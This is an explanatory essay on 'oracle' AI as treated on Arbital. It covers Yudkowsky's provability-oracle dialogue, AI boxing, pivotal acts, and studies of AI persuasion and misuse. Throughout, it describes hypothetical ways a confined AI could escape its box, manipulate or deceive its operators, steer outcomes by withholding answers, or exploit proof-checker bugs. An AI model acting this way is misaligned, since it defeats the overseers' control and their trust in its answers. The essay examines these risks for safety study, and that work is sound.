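# Oracle AI on Arbital: would a superintelligence that only answers questions be safe?

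## What Arbital means by an oracle, and why people hoped it would be safe

In AI safety, an oracle is a very capable AI that its makers intend to affect the world only by answering questions. The idea comes out of a debate about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. Researchers in that debate worry that a superintelligence whose goals differ from what people want could do irreversible damage. An oracle looks like a way to avoid this, because people would read its answers and do the acting themselves. *Oracle AI*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong by pedrochaves, Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

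Arbital was a reference website that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the programmer Alexei Andreev began building in January 2015. According to Andreev's *Arbital postmortem* (2018), they wanted a better Wikipedia with AI safety as its main topic, but shifted to mathematics in 2016 because they doubted that AI safety alone would make the site respected. The project ended in 2017. By then Yudkowsky had written roughly a quarter of a million words for it, according to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025), the LessWrong team's announcement that it had moved the pages to its own site. An older mirror, GreaterWrong, also hosts the pages.

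An archived index of Arbital lists Yudkowsky as the author of the Oracle page. LessWrong's copy, *Oracle*, shows no creation date, but its last edit was by Andreev on 16 December 2015, so the text comes from Arbital's first year.

### A very short page

Arbital's *Oracle* is a very short page with a two-sentence definition. It describes oracles as a subtype of genies (AIs that carry out limited tasks for their users) "putatively designed to safely answer questions, and only to answer questions". "Putatively" matters because the definition concerns what the designers intend the system to do, so a machine can be an oracle by design and still turn out to do something else. People often assume that an oracle is also boxed, meaning cut off from most ways of affecting the outside world, and some treat the study of oracles and the study of boxed AI as one subject. The page also links to a dialogue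 about a machine that reports only whether a theorem has a proof, and to two broader pages on types of AI.

The only other thing on the page is a reader's complaint that the word "oracle" already had another meaning. In computability theory, an oracle is a black box that instantly computes some function or answers some class of yes-or-no questions, possibly a class that no program could answer. The classic example is the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. No program can do this, but theorists suppose that a box could and ask what else they could compute with its help.

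*No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn't know*, a LessWrong post, describes a box that tells you whether any given statement has a proof in Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. Such a box can also tell you whether a program halts. You ask it whether the axioms prove that the program halts after some number of steps. If the answer is yes, the program halts, because the axioms are true of the ordinary whole numbers. If the answer is no, the program runs forever, because if it halted, the finite record of its steps could be written out as a proof. Conversely, a box that tells you whether programs halt can also tell you whether a statement has a proof. You write a program that searches through every possible proof and stops if it finds one for that statement, then ask whether the program halts.

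The reader conceded that this might be nitpicking, and that Arbital was only following Bostrom's usage. Still, the two meanings differ. A theorist's oracle is right by stipulation and nobody has to build it, while people disagree about whether anyone can rely on an AI oracle's answers.

### One request, three machines

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts advanced AI into what it calls castes. In the summary that Katja Grace (2014) wrote for a reading group, *Superintelligence 15*, an oracle does nothing but answer questions, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, and a sovereign acts autonomously in pursuit of objectives that may be very long-range. (Bostrom's fourth caste, the tool, is software that does not behave like an agent with goals.)

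Suppose somebody asks each of the three to cure a particular disease. The oracle returns a document describing a molecule, how to make it, and the reasons to expect it to work. Chemists, doctors and regulators then decide whether to act on it. The genie orders materials, operates the laboratory and makes the drug itself, perhaps treats the patients, and stops when it is done. A sovereign acts without waiting for requests, so it might already have cured the disease as part of a larger plan of its own, or it might have judged that something else mattered more.

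Bostrom gives a pocket calculator as an example of a narrow oracle. A commenter on Grace's summary added search engines as oracles, industrial robots as genies and automated trading systems as sovereigns. According to Grace, Bostrom thinks the line between genies and sovereigns is fine. He also thinks each type could more or less emulate the others, so they differ as approaches to control but hardly at all in what they could ultimately achieve.

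Bostrom lists oracles, genies and sovereigns as separate types. Arbital classifies the oracle as a kind of genie, which it formally calls task-directed AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI competent across the whole range of intellectual work). However, Arbital's *Strategic AGI typology* also lists the oracle on the same level as task-directed and autonomous AGI. Classifying the oracle as a genie makes sense because "Answer this question" is itself an order of limited scope, so whatever makes it hard to build a machine that safely carries out limited orders also makes it hard to build an oracle.

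Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists several of these difficulties. One is low impact, which means getting a task done with as few side effects as possible. Another is mild optimization. An AI told to paint one car pink should paint one car and stop, rather than keep working for tiny improvements in its score. Its designers must also convey the intended goal accurately and make sure that the goal survives if the system modifies itself. These difficulties remain when the output is text. An oracle that always prefers a slightly more accurate answer has a reason to acquire more computing power. pedrochaves and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which it turns all the matter outside its box into computing hardware to improve a single answer.

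Arbital adds another open problem, specific to oracles. Someone has to write a utility function (the rule the system uses to score possible outcomes) that gives the oracle no incentive to leave its box or to "optimize its programmers", meaning to steer the people who read its answers toward outcomes it scores highly.

In an older essay that Grace quotes, Yudkowsky argued that even a system that only answers questions must pursue goals. Superintelligent answers are a tiny fraction of all possible outputs, and to find one the system must choose what to learn, which lines of thought to pursue and how to improve its own code. He argued that people overlook this because telling someone the time doesn't feel like pursuing a goal, even though producing the reply takes a lot of goal-directed work. The argument is persuasive about the search for answers, but it gives weaker support to the idea that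 a system which searches hard for answers must also care what happens in the world after it has given them. Bostrom allowed that an oracle might not be an agent, and Grace listed the feasibility of such an oracle as an open research question.

### Boxes and oracles are different things

"Only answers questions" describes an AI's purpose, while "boxed" describes a restriction on its channels, the routes by which it can affect anything outside itself. The two often go together, but they don't have to. A question-answering system with free access to the internet is an oracle without a box. An AI that runs a simulated economy inside a sealed computer, pursuing long-range plans for its simulated citizens, is boxed but isn't an oracle. In Arbital's *Boxed AI*, Yudkowsky allows for boxed AIs that aren't oracles, since the AI may answer questions or "perform whatever other activity" its makers have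 in mind.

Yudkowsky divides boxing theory into three parts. The most straightforward is building sandboxes, computers and simulated environments that give the AI nothing it can use to influence the outside. The second is studying how an AI might exploit the remaining channels, above all the one to its human operators. The third is designing the AI's preferences so that it has an incentive to answer accurately and none to leave the box or manipulate anyone. This is the oracle's utility-function problem again, which suggests that Yudkowsky did not expect confinement alone to be enough.

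Yudkowsky says the central difficulty is finding a channel that the AI cannot use to manipulate the operators and that still carries information important enough to change the course of events. In the disease example, instructions for making a new drug might fill fifty pages, which gives an AI much cleverer than its reader a lot of room to persuade the reader or to include a step whose real purpose the reader misses. Limiting the channel to a single yes or no removes most of that room, but the AI can then no longer give the instructions. Yudkowsky's dialogue *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, linked from the Oracle page, examines an extreme case of this tradeoff.

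### The case for hope

People who know these objections have still thought oracles worth pursuing, and for reasons better than "it has no hands".

In *Re: Passive AI*, a message to a mailing list, Bostrom (2005) argued mainly that an oracle's goal is easier to write down than that of the rival proposal at the time. That proposal was to have an AI remake the world according to humanity's "extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Bostrom sketched an oracle instructed to find the most accurate answer it could within five seconds, using specified circuits and sources of information, and print it on ten pages. He granted that it would need safety rules against crude failures such as turning the universe into a computer. Given those rules, people could ask for cancer drugs, or for advice on how to build more ambitious AI, and learn what would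 probably happen before committing to anything. He added that an unwise user might put dangerous questions to an oracle, but without one would presumably build an unsafe world-changing AI directly.

Stuart Armstrong later observed, in *Why safe Oracle AI is easier than safe general AI*, that Hitler and Gandhi would want utterly different things from an AI that acts on values, but would both tell an oracle to stay in the box and answer accurately. One commenter objected that both would also agree on "obey my commands". The reply was that this defines a genie, but not a safe genie, which would have to understand the intention behind each command, and that it is a judgement call which of the two is harder to make safe. That seems fair. Armstrong's argument shows that an oracle's makers can postpone the dispute over values, but they still have to define "accurately", and the dispute returns when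 someone must decide which questions to allow.

According to Arbital, limited tasks also help. A task has an end, so the system needs only limited effort, and it can stop to ask the user when an instruction is ambiguous. Describing one safe result is probably easier than describing everything people value. A limited task may also need only limited abilities. Yudkowsky's *Limited AGI* (2017) describes the aim as "don't run the search", rather than trying to ensure that a dangerous search turns out well. However, greater ability is useful for almost any task, so designers would have to suppress the drive towards it throughout the system. Yudkowsky estimates that moving from a sovereign to a genie might only reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". A genie's users would also be tempted to abuse their position for as long as they use it, whereas a sovereign's builders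 face that temptation mainly during development.

With an oracle, nothing happens until a person reads the answer and chooses to act on it, so people also have time to examine the answer first. They can test a drug on cells before they give it to patients, and they can check a formal proof with a simple program without trusting the system that found it. According to Grace, Bostrom concluded that anyone planning to keep a genie under tight physical containment might do better to deny it that access to the world and ask it for blueprints.

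In the comments on Arbital's genie page, Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano debated how much safety comes from consulting a human. Christiano thought that consulting people on every medium-term or long-term decision would soon become impractical. He imagined replacing a genie that is safe because it consults a human with one that consults the human only occasionally and otherwise predicts what the human would have said. He claimed that the replacement fails catastrophically only if it predicts wrongly or if the original would have failed too. If so, the human's presence adds little beyond what a good predictor could supply. Yudkowsky feared a failure that involves no wrong prediction, in which a powerful search finds a proposal that the human really would approve but that kills the human.

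That exchange was about genies, but it also applies to oracles. A person's approval is good evidence for a proposal unless the proposal was selected for its power to win approval. For example, one open problem on Arbital's list is how an AI can explain things to its programmers without choosing whichever explanation scores highest on seeming like a good one. Independent tests, such as those on cell cultures, are more reliable than approval because persuasion can't change their results, but many of the questions people would most like to ask (which policy is wiser, which AI design is safe) have no such test. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, the main academic study of the idea, concluded only that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI.

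### Pivotal acts

Arbital asks both whether an oracle would be safe and what a safe one would be good for. Its standard for the second question is unusually demanding, and rests on the idea of a pivotal act. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines this as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. By late 2021, researchers were using the term for events that drastically change the situation, either by securing a win or by making one far more likely.

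The examples set a demanding standard. An AI that prevented every hostile superintelligence from arising, even temporarily, would meet it. So might one that scanned fifty human researchers and simulated them at 10,000 times normal speed, since they could do centuries of work on AI safety while days or weeks passed outside. Curing cancer does not count, so the oracle that supplied the cure for a disease would have done a great deal of good without doing anything pivotal. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that was still open at the time, does not count either, nor does making a billion dollars on the stock market.

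Arbital deliberately defines "pivotal" narrowly, because when somebody shows that a favourite project matters less than its supporters thought, the supporters are tempted to argue that it is still "relevant" through some chain of indirect effects. For example, they might say that a theorem-proving oracle would help to save the world by advancing mathematics, which helps AI safety research. But mathematics and safety research both have many other inputs, so one more contribution seldom changes the result. Arbital compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which a few cards are superintelligences, good or bad. Dealing one per cent slower is not pivotal. Even raising the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 51% is "highly desirable, but not pivotal".

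This was a sensible rule for MIRI, a small research group deciding where to spend its effort. It is more debatable as a test of whether an oracle is worth building. Raising humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point would be an enormous good by ordinary standards, and several such gains could add up. Someone who shares all of Yudkowsky's fears about manipulation might still want a safe oracle for the cures alone. Arbital replies that the cures would leave humanity facing the same risk as before.

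## The dialogue about a machine that only reports whether theorems are provable

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Alice thinks an AI that only answers questions is obviously safer than one that acts, and she can't see why anyone works on the other kind. Bob keeps finding ways for her design to fail, and each time she adds a restriction. Yudkowsky wrote out only the first half in full. The second half is still notes, mostly a line or so per speaker, under a reminder to finish the conversation.

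### Alice's restrictions and Bob's answers

Alice first proposes that the AI's goal should be to answer questions and do nothing else. Bob replies that the system's safety then depends on how well its builders can write that goal down and keep it stable. The goal is hard to formalize, and if the builders get it slightly wrong, they will have made a superintelligence with a different goal.

Alice then imagines the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robots attached and a single radio link to send back answers, so that even an AI with the wrong goal would be stuck there. Bob doubts that people can list everything a far more intelligent system might try. For example, the currents in the machine's circuits affect the radio waves that leave the chamber, so its computations already affect something outside.

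Alice next proposes hiding information from the AI. It would run inside three layers of simulation, and nobody would tell it about its hardware, so it could not work out which of its computations affect the outside world. The full text stops here, but in the notes Bob answers that the AI can still manipulate the people who read its answers. Alice decides not to tell it about people, and Bob says it could deduce a great deal by examining its own code.

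So Alice cuts each answer to a few bits, where one bit is a yes or no. Bob points out that the time the machine takes to reply also carries information, and she agrees to control the timing. He asks what interesting question has such a short answer. Alice suggests asking which of two policies would do more to get humanity out of danger from AI.

Even a one-bit answer can be a deliberate lie. Alice hopes the AI would have no reason to lie, because it cannot coordinate with AIs that don't exist yet. Bob says it can, and that there is a proof, though it's unclear from the notes which proof he means. If he is right, the AI might recommend whichever policy makes a hostile successor more likely.

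Alice's last design removes the need to trust the answer. People choose a theorem in advance, and the AI tries to prove it from the standard axioms of mathematics. A verifier checks the proof and outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 otherwise. Thermite then destroys the verifier, and nobody reads the proof. If the verifier works, the AI cannot get a 1 for a statement that has no proof. It can only choose whether to supply a proof when one exists. Bob agrees that this complete system might work.

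### Safe but useless

Bob adds that, unfortunately, the machine is now useless. Alice suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and Bob asks how that would save the world. She says the machine could take mathematics further than people would get in two hundred years. Bob answers that MIRI's researchers had almost never known exactly which theorem they wanted while being unsure whether it was provable, and when that did happen, it lasted about a week. He says that if they had owned the machine from the start, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but theirs would be ahead by a week or a month, because most of their work is thinking up the theorems.

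Alice then proposes letting the machine also suggest theorems, perhaps with the outline of an AI design. Bob objects that this would again give it many ways to influence how people build AI. The design might contain a trap even if the theorem is true.

Yudkowsky concludes that a restricted AI that looks easy or safe often isn't, and that people tend to overestimate how much safety a restriction buys. Once they correct for this, the restrictions they need often leave the machine with no obvious use. He therefore thinks anyone who proposes a restricted AI should say exactly how they would use it to save the world, because the details often reveal that the plan is either unsafe or not very useful. Arbital's page on pivotal acts gives a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it as an extreme example of something perfectly safe but useless. The same page says that some reader may yet think of a spectacular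 use for the provability oracle, and that MIRI would then make it a research priority.

### The trade between safety and usefulness

Bob's reasoning comes down to comparing two products. An oracle is the better choice only if

(chance the oracle is safe) × (chance a safe oracle secures the future) > (chance the genie is safe) × (chance a safe genie secures the future).

Some made-up numbers illustrate this. If an oracle has a 0.5 chance of being safe, and a safe one has a 0.1 chance of securing the future, the chance of both is 0.05. If a genie has only a 0.1 chance of being safe, but a safe one has a 0.8 chance of securing the future, the chance of both is 0.08. The genie is the better choice even though the oracle is five times as likely to be safe, because a safe genie is eight times as likely to secure the future.

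Bob thinks people misjudge both numbers for the oracle. A conversational oracle is less safe than Alice supposes, so its first number is lower. Asking it to write the code for a genie would make it as useful as the genie, but would also bring back the genie's dangers. The provability oracle's first number is close to 1, but Bob thinks its second number is close to 0.

### What people can learn from yes-or-no answers

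A commenter on Yudkowsky's dialogue compared the provability oracle to a program that solves satisfiability problems. Solving one means determining whether any combination of values for some true-or-false variables meets every condition on a list. A "yes" doesn't tell you the combination, but another comment pointed out that you can find it by asking more questions.

Suppose A or B must be true, B must be false, and C must be true whenever A is. You ask whether there is a solution with A true (yes), then one with A and B both true (no), then one with A true, B false and C true (yes), which completes the solution. A problem with 1,000 variables has about 10³⁰¹ possible combinations, but if it has a solution, you can find one with 1,000 questions.

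This makes the machine more useful but less safe. An AI that withholds a proof can turn a true "yes" into a "no". It can't pass off a wrong solution, because you can check the final result. But if there are many solutions, it can steer you to the one it prefers by hiding the others. Over 1,000 questions, that gives it up to 1,000 bits of influence, about as much information as a long sentence. The commenter assumed an AI that always does its best to answer, and thought one that sometimes declines could cause trouble anyway.

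A 2022 proposal was meant to close this gap with interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a powerful but untrusted prover and makes random choices that the prover can't foresee. For example, if you can't taste the difference between two brands of cola, you can still test a friend who says they can. If you pour the drinks in a random order twenty times, a friend who is only guessing has less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting them all right. Computer scientists have proved that such exchanges can settle any yes-or-no question that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation took. This includes confirming that a problem has no solution of a certain kind. People could therefore ask for the shortest solution, or the alphabetically first if several are equally short. Only one answer fits that description, so the AI can only supply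 that answer or fail.

The proposal suggested using such a machine to design nanotechnology, which might allow a pivotal act. One reader replied that an output of 1 would only prove that a design exists, which would not help much if the design was still hard to find. The proposer answered that repeated questions would recover the design. That reply works, but the proposal also lists harder problems. Somebody has to describe the desired design in exact mathematics, and nobody knows how to do that for most of the questions that matter. Answering the questions might also take the prover far too much computation.

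Finally, the AI could fail on purpose, answering only the questions that lead people towards a plan it favours. The author considered this potentially fatal. People could decide in advance which question would follow each possible answer, but they would need a complete strategy before starting. They could also switch off an AI that seemed to be holding back, but to recognise this they would have to know how hard each question was.

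Bob was therefore wrong if he meant that one-bit answers can't add up to anything substantial. His point about thinking up theorems is stronger, because someone still has to write the question. If the specification fails to rule out some danger, a dangerous design can satisfy it, even if the AI had no influence over which design came out.

### How far to trust the checker

Alice's last design also depends on the verifier. In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) treated existing computer algebra systems, which solve equations and simplify formulas, as primitive oracles for a single subject that a larger AI might consult. These systems make mistakes in special cases. One gave the integral of xⁿ as xⁿ⁺¹/(n+1), which is wrong when n is −1, because the integral is then the natural logarithm of x. Another error came from simplifying a fraction before solving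 an equation, which produced a false solution at a point where the original expression is undefined.

These slips rarely trouble a physicist, but Sarma and Hay worried that a more general AI could exploit them to mislead its users. They recommended proof checkers, because checking a proof usually takes far less computation than finding one, and they had more confidence in results that separately built systems agree on.

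Their examples come from algebra software, whereas proof checkers are designed to justify every step. But proof checkers also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it's even, and tripling it and adding one when it's odd, you always reach 1. Lean, a widely used language for computer-checked proofs, accepted the disproof. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, traced the error to a missing check in the kernel, the core program that decides whether a proof is valid (*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, 2026). A week-old version of an independent checker also accepted the proof, because of an unrelated bug.

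The kernel bug made it possible to prove a contradiction, and in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction. An AI that knew about the bug could have made Alice's machine output 1 for any theorem it chose. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the report.

De Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that by October 2026 Lean came with four additional checkers. Anthropic's AI, Claude, wrote one of them under close human supervision, along with a proof that the checker cannot accept a contradiction if standard set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so the new checker's guarantee depends partly on that kernel. Translating the checker into machine code could also introduce errors, and a second version in another programming language guards against this.

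This is a much stronger form of the safeguard that Sarma and Hay suggested. It would be very hard for an invalid proof to pass all of these programs at once, though in the Collatz case one proof got past two checkers by using a different bug in each. And Bob was worried about an AI much more capable than the people who write the checkers.

Checking a proof also doesn't show that people stated the theorem they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. In this version, no natural numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In Alice's design, people write the theorem themselves, so the AI can't tamper with it, but they can still make this kind of mistake.

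### The Riemann hypothesis in 2026

Alice's own example was the Riemann hypothesis, and on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of it that he had found with Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Several checkers then accepted the proof, working from an inert copy so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

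The mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported separate checks with the same result.

This is good evidence for part of Alice's idea. People wrote a short statement, an AI helped produce a proof far too long for anyone to read in a day, and programs verified the proof without anyone having to trust the AI.

Bob's claim that the result would not save the world has also held so far. Yudkowsky took the proof as a warning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him calling the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Yudkowsky compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which is not yet weapons-grade but comes from a process that might soon produce something deadly. He reasoned that the same methods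 should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including building better AI. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, also considered the opposite possibility, that the ability to solve such problems doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding.

Alpöge and Claude's collaboration was very different from Alice's design, though. Alpöge guided the approach, Claude contributed ideas as well as technical work, and Alpöge published the entire proof. Alice's machine would have output a 1 and destroyed everything else. Mathematicians would have learned very little from that 1 because, as Williams notes, most of them had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true. They hope to learn from the argument itself. Within two days Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide to it with the help of several AI systems.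 Anyone who ran Alice's machine would also be tempted to keep the proof and read it, and would then be reading a very long message from an AI they had decided not to trust.

### Oracles that write plans

If answers alone aren't useful enough, an oracle could write whole plans for people to carry out. In an online discussion of this idea, one participant argued that such an oracle would be no safer than a genie for the most important tasks. Real projects run into surprises. Even a plan for ten experiments with three possible results each needs 3¹⁰ = 59,049 branches, and the right response to a surprising result is often to rethink the whole problem, which nobody can script in advance.

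The participant expected such an oracle to do one of four things. It might find no plan, or run out of time and memory, and in either case it would be useless. It might produce a plan whose main step is to build another AI that can react to events, which people would then have to make safe. Or it might ask for a constant stream of observations and return one small, hard-to-understand instruction after another, which would make it a genie acting through people.

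Others in the discussion tested the argument on chess. An oracle can't list all of a beginner's moves in advance, because the opponent's replies create too many possibilities. But it might write a book of new concepts that made difficult positions much easier to judge. One sceptic thought the limit would be how fast a reader can learn, then changed sides after hearing about research in which carefully chosen examples greatly sped up learning. The participant who began the argument granted that a cure for cancer might need only a huge amount of fast trial and error, but knew of no pivotal act that looked so easy.

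The argument is strongest against a single plan for a long and unpredictable project. It is weaker when people consult the oracle in stages and can understand and test each step before taking the next. They lose that protection if the instructions come too fast to check or if nobody can see their purpose.

### Many small gains or one decisive act

Bob rejects every modest use of an oracle because none would secure the future on its own. Critics of the pivotal-act standard think it draws an artificial line through a continuous range of actions and encourages people to look for heroic ones. One critic pointed out that engineers make a nuclear power plant safe with many overlapping precautions, and expected most AI safety to come about the same way.

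Defenders of the standard replied that AI is too new for such comparisons to settle much. They also said that combining many vaguely helpful plans does not end the danger. The critic accepted that it is useful to ask what safe outcome a plan is supposed to lead to.

This disagreement can change the result of Bob's comparison, which assigns no value to a safe oracle that leaves humanity roughly where it was. Suppose humanity would then still have an 8% chance of surviving by other means, and an unsafe AI of either kind would eliminate that chance. With the same made-up numbers as before, the oracle is now slightly ahead. It scores 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.08) = 0.086, while the genie scores 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.08), or about 0.082, and building neither scores 0.08.

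If the chance of success by other means is 20%, the oracle scores 0.14, the genie 0.084 and building neither 0.2. People who think humanity is almost certainly lost without a decisive act therefore have reason to side with Bob. More hopeful people have reason to prefer an oracle to a genie, but with these numbers they also have reason not to build the oracle until its chance of being safe is above about 71%.

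## How an oracle could do harm or be misused: Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's analysis

In *Thinking Inside the Box*, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Minds and Machines* in 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom ask how people could control and use an oracle much more intelligent than themselves. Bob mostly worries about an AI that works against the people who question it, but several of the dangers discussed in the paper would remain even if the oracle were perfectly obedient.

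Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom imagine the oracle as a program on isolated hardware. People type in questions, it replies in text, and they can reset it between questions. Some of the control methods they review limit what the oracle can do by restricting its physical connections or its knowledge. Others shape its goals so that it has no reason to do harm even if it could. Alarms detect misbehaviour and shut the system down.

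Bob's objections to Alice's designs apply to both the restrictions and the goals. An alarm has a different weakness. It only helps if it goes off before the damage is done.

### True answers that don't help

An oracle's answers can be accurate but useless or misleading. Suppose a government asks what will happen if it builds a certain dam, and the oracle answers, "The river will be lower downstream." The government already knew that. If the dam is going to crack within ten years, the answer is also dangerously misleading because it leaves this out.

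The answer therefore also has to be informative, which is a human concept that is hard to define for a machine. If the designers reward the oracle for the amount of information it gives, it can earn the reward by listing the temperature of every stone in the riverbed. If they reward it for satisfying the ministers, it has a reason to tell them what they want to hear. The information the ministers need depends on what they already know, what they care about, and which facts would change their decision.

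This weakens Armstrong's argument that Hitler and Gandhi would give an oracle the same instructions. Both might tell it to answer accurately, but they would want to hear about different consequences of the same policy. An oracle that could judge what each needed to know would have to understand a good deal about human values, which is the problem oracles were supposed to let people postpone.

The difficulty is smaller for narrow questions, such as whether a bridge will carry forty tonnes. People can also ask follow-up questions, but the ministers won't ask about cracks unless the possibility occurs to them.

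### Influence through answers

Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for oracle AI*, warned that people who used an oracle would be vulnerable to traps, social engineering (manipulating people into giving help or access) and becoming dependent on it. In the best-known early evidence, Yudkowsky played a boxed AI in a series of text chats and persuaded some of the people playing its guards to let it out, though he never published the conversations.

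Much better evidence now comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

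The AI moved people about 13 points further than the neutral chat did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them about 8 points, even though they had chosen the topics, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to people.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. This suggests shorter answers would reduce an oracle's influence, but the restricted AI still moved people by nearly 10 points. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt lied to had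 almost no connection with the share of a persuader's claims that were wrong.

Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring about a single conversation, but less so about an oracle that people consult every day, or about an irreversible decision that they make straight after reading the answer.

Unlike these AIs, an oracle would be instructed to answer questions, not to persuade. But its makers could accidentally train it to persuade by rewarding answers that people found convincing. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. In one experiment, a second model chose from a dozen or more possible replies the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. For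 the open-source models, this added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Lying probably didn't cause the increase, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The more persuasive models made more claims, and more of those claims tended to be wrong.

A model can also shift opinions without being told to. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had 616 people talk aloud with a model about the merits of feminism. Opinions became more favourable even in the group where the model had no instructions to defend a position.

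An oracle's effect on people's actions matters more than its effect on their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured how many people signed a real petition, giving their name and email address, after talking to an AI for about seven minutes. These conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a neutral conversation. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that gathered the most signatures. Testing whether an oracle changes its readers' opinions might therefore miss its effect on their behaviour.

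Signing a petition is much easier than breaking a safety rule, and the participants were paid to take part, so these experiments don't show that an oracle could talk trained staff into releasing it. But the experiments used models far less capable than the superintelligence that worried Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom.

### Owners who ask for harmful things

An oracle can do exactly what its owners want and still cause a disaster, because they may want something harmful. A group with the only superintelligent oracle could ask it how to win a war, how to break into its rivals' computers, or how to stay in power indefinitely. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also worried about races to build the first oracle. Safety work takes time, so a group that skips it may win.

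A recent case shows how dangerous an answer can be by itself. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They said the public was in no immediate danger and that newer standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, do not have these weaknesses. Both now plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

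The findings would be dangerous if the wrong people learned them, even if no AI had deceived anybody or left its box. These researchers warned the people who could fix the problem, but a criminal group could have used the same findings to steal. The companies are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. To do this, they have to decide which questions their models should refuse to answer, and the makers of an oracle would have to do the same.

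### Pressure to let the oracle act

Even if one group handles its oracle safely, others may not, because keeping one AI in its box does nothing to make other people want to box theirs. Kaj Sotala raised this objection in a forum discussion, *Focus on technical solutions to x-risk rather than political or societal*.

Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) gave several reasons people might deliberately free an AI. A company that lets an AI run its business may outcompete one that waits for human approval. Some people may think that confining an AI is wrong, and others may be convinced that theirs is safe. Someone dying or losing a war might reasonably decide that a dangerous AI is their best chance. Companies already accept large risks from automation. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million to a software fault, and Sotala took this as a sign that some firms would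 hand control to an AI if the likely profit was large enough.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) see the same pressure in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mainly by researchers at Google DeepMind. They accept that a superintelligent system could in theory answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. But they expect the most influential systems to be fully autonomous, because human feedback is slow and expensive. If a project takes 500 steps and an engineer spends two minutes approving each one, the approvals alone take almost 17 hours.

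An oracle could also end up in control without anybody releasing it. Sotala describes an AI that has been reliable for so long that people act on its recommendations automatically. Officials have an extra reason to follow its advice, because doing so protects them from blame if something goes wrong. People still formally make every decision, but nobody really checks the advice.

According to Genewein and colleagues, an oracle whose only goal is to reduce its future prediction errors might have an incentive to make the world more predictable and to get people to ask easier questions. For this reason, some later designs are meant to make the oracle indifferent to whether anyone reads its answers.

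In the forum discussion, one participant told Sotala that everyone who had done useful work on oracles already understood the problem that others would build them too. In the participant's view, the world is lost if several organisations have oracles for long, so the real question is whether a group could save the world if it had the only oracle for six months. Sotala could not find this idea in the published papers, including the 2012 one. The participant replied that researchers could hardly have put it in an academic article at the time, and that it would have sounded like a request to let them run the universe.

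If that is the plan, it makes the danger of misuse worse, because it relies on one group working against a deadline with enormous power that nobody can check.

### Minds inside the machine

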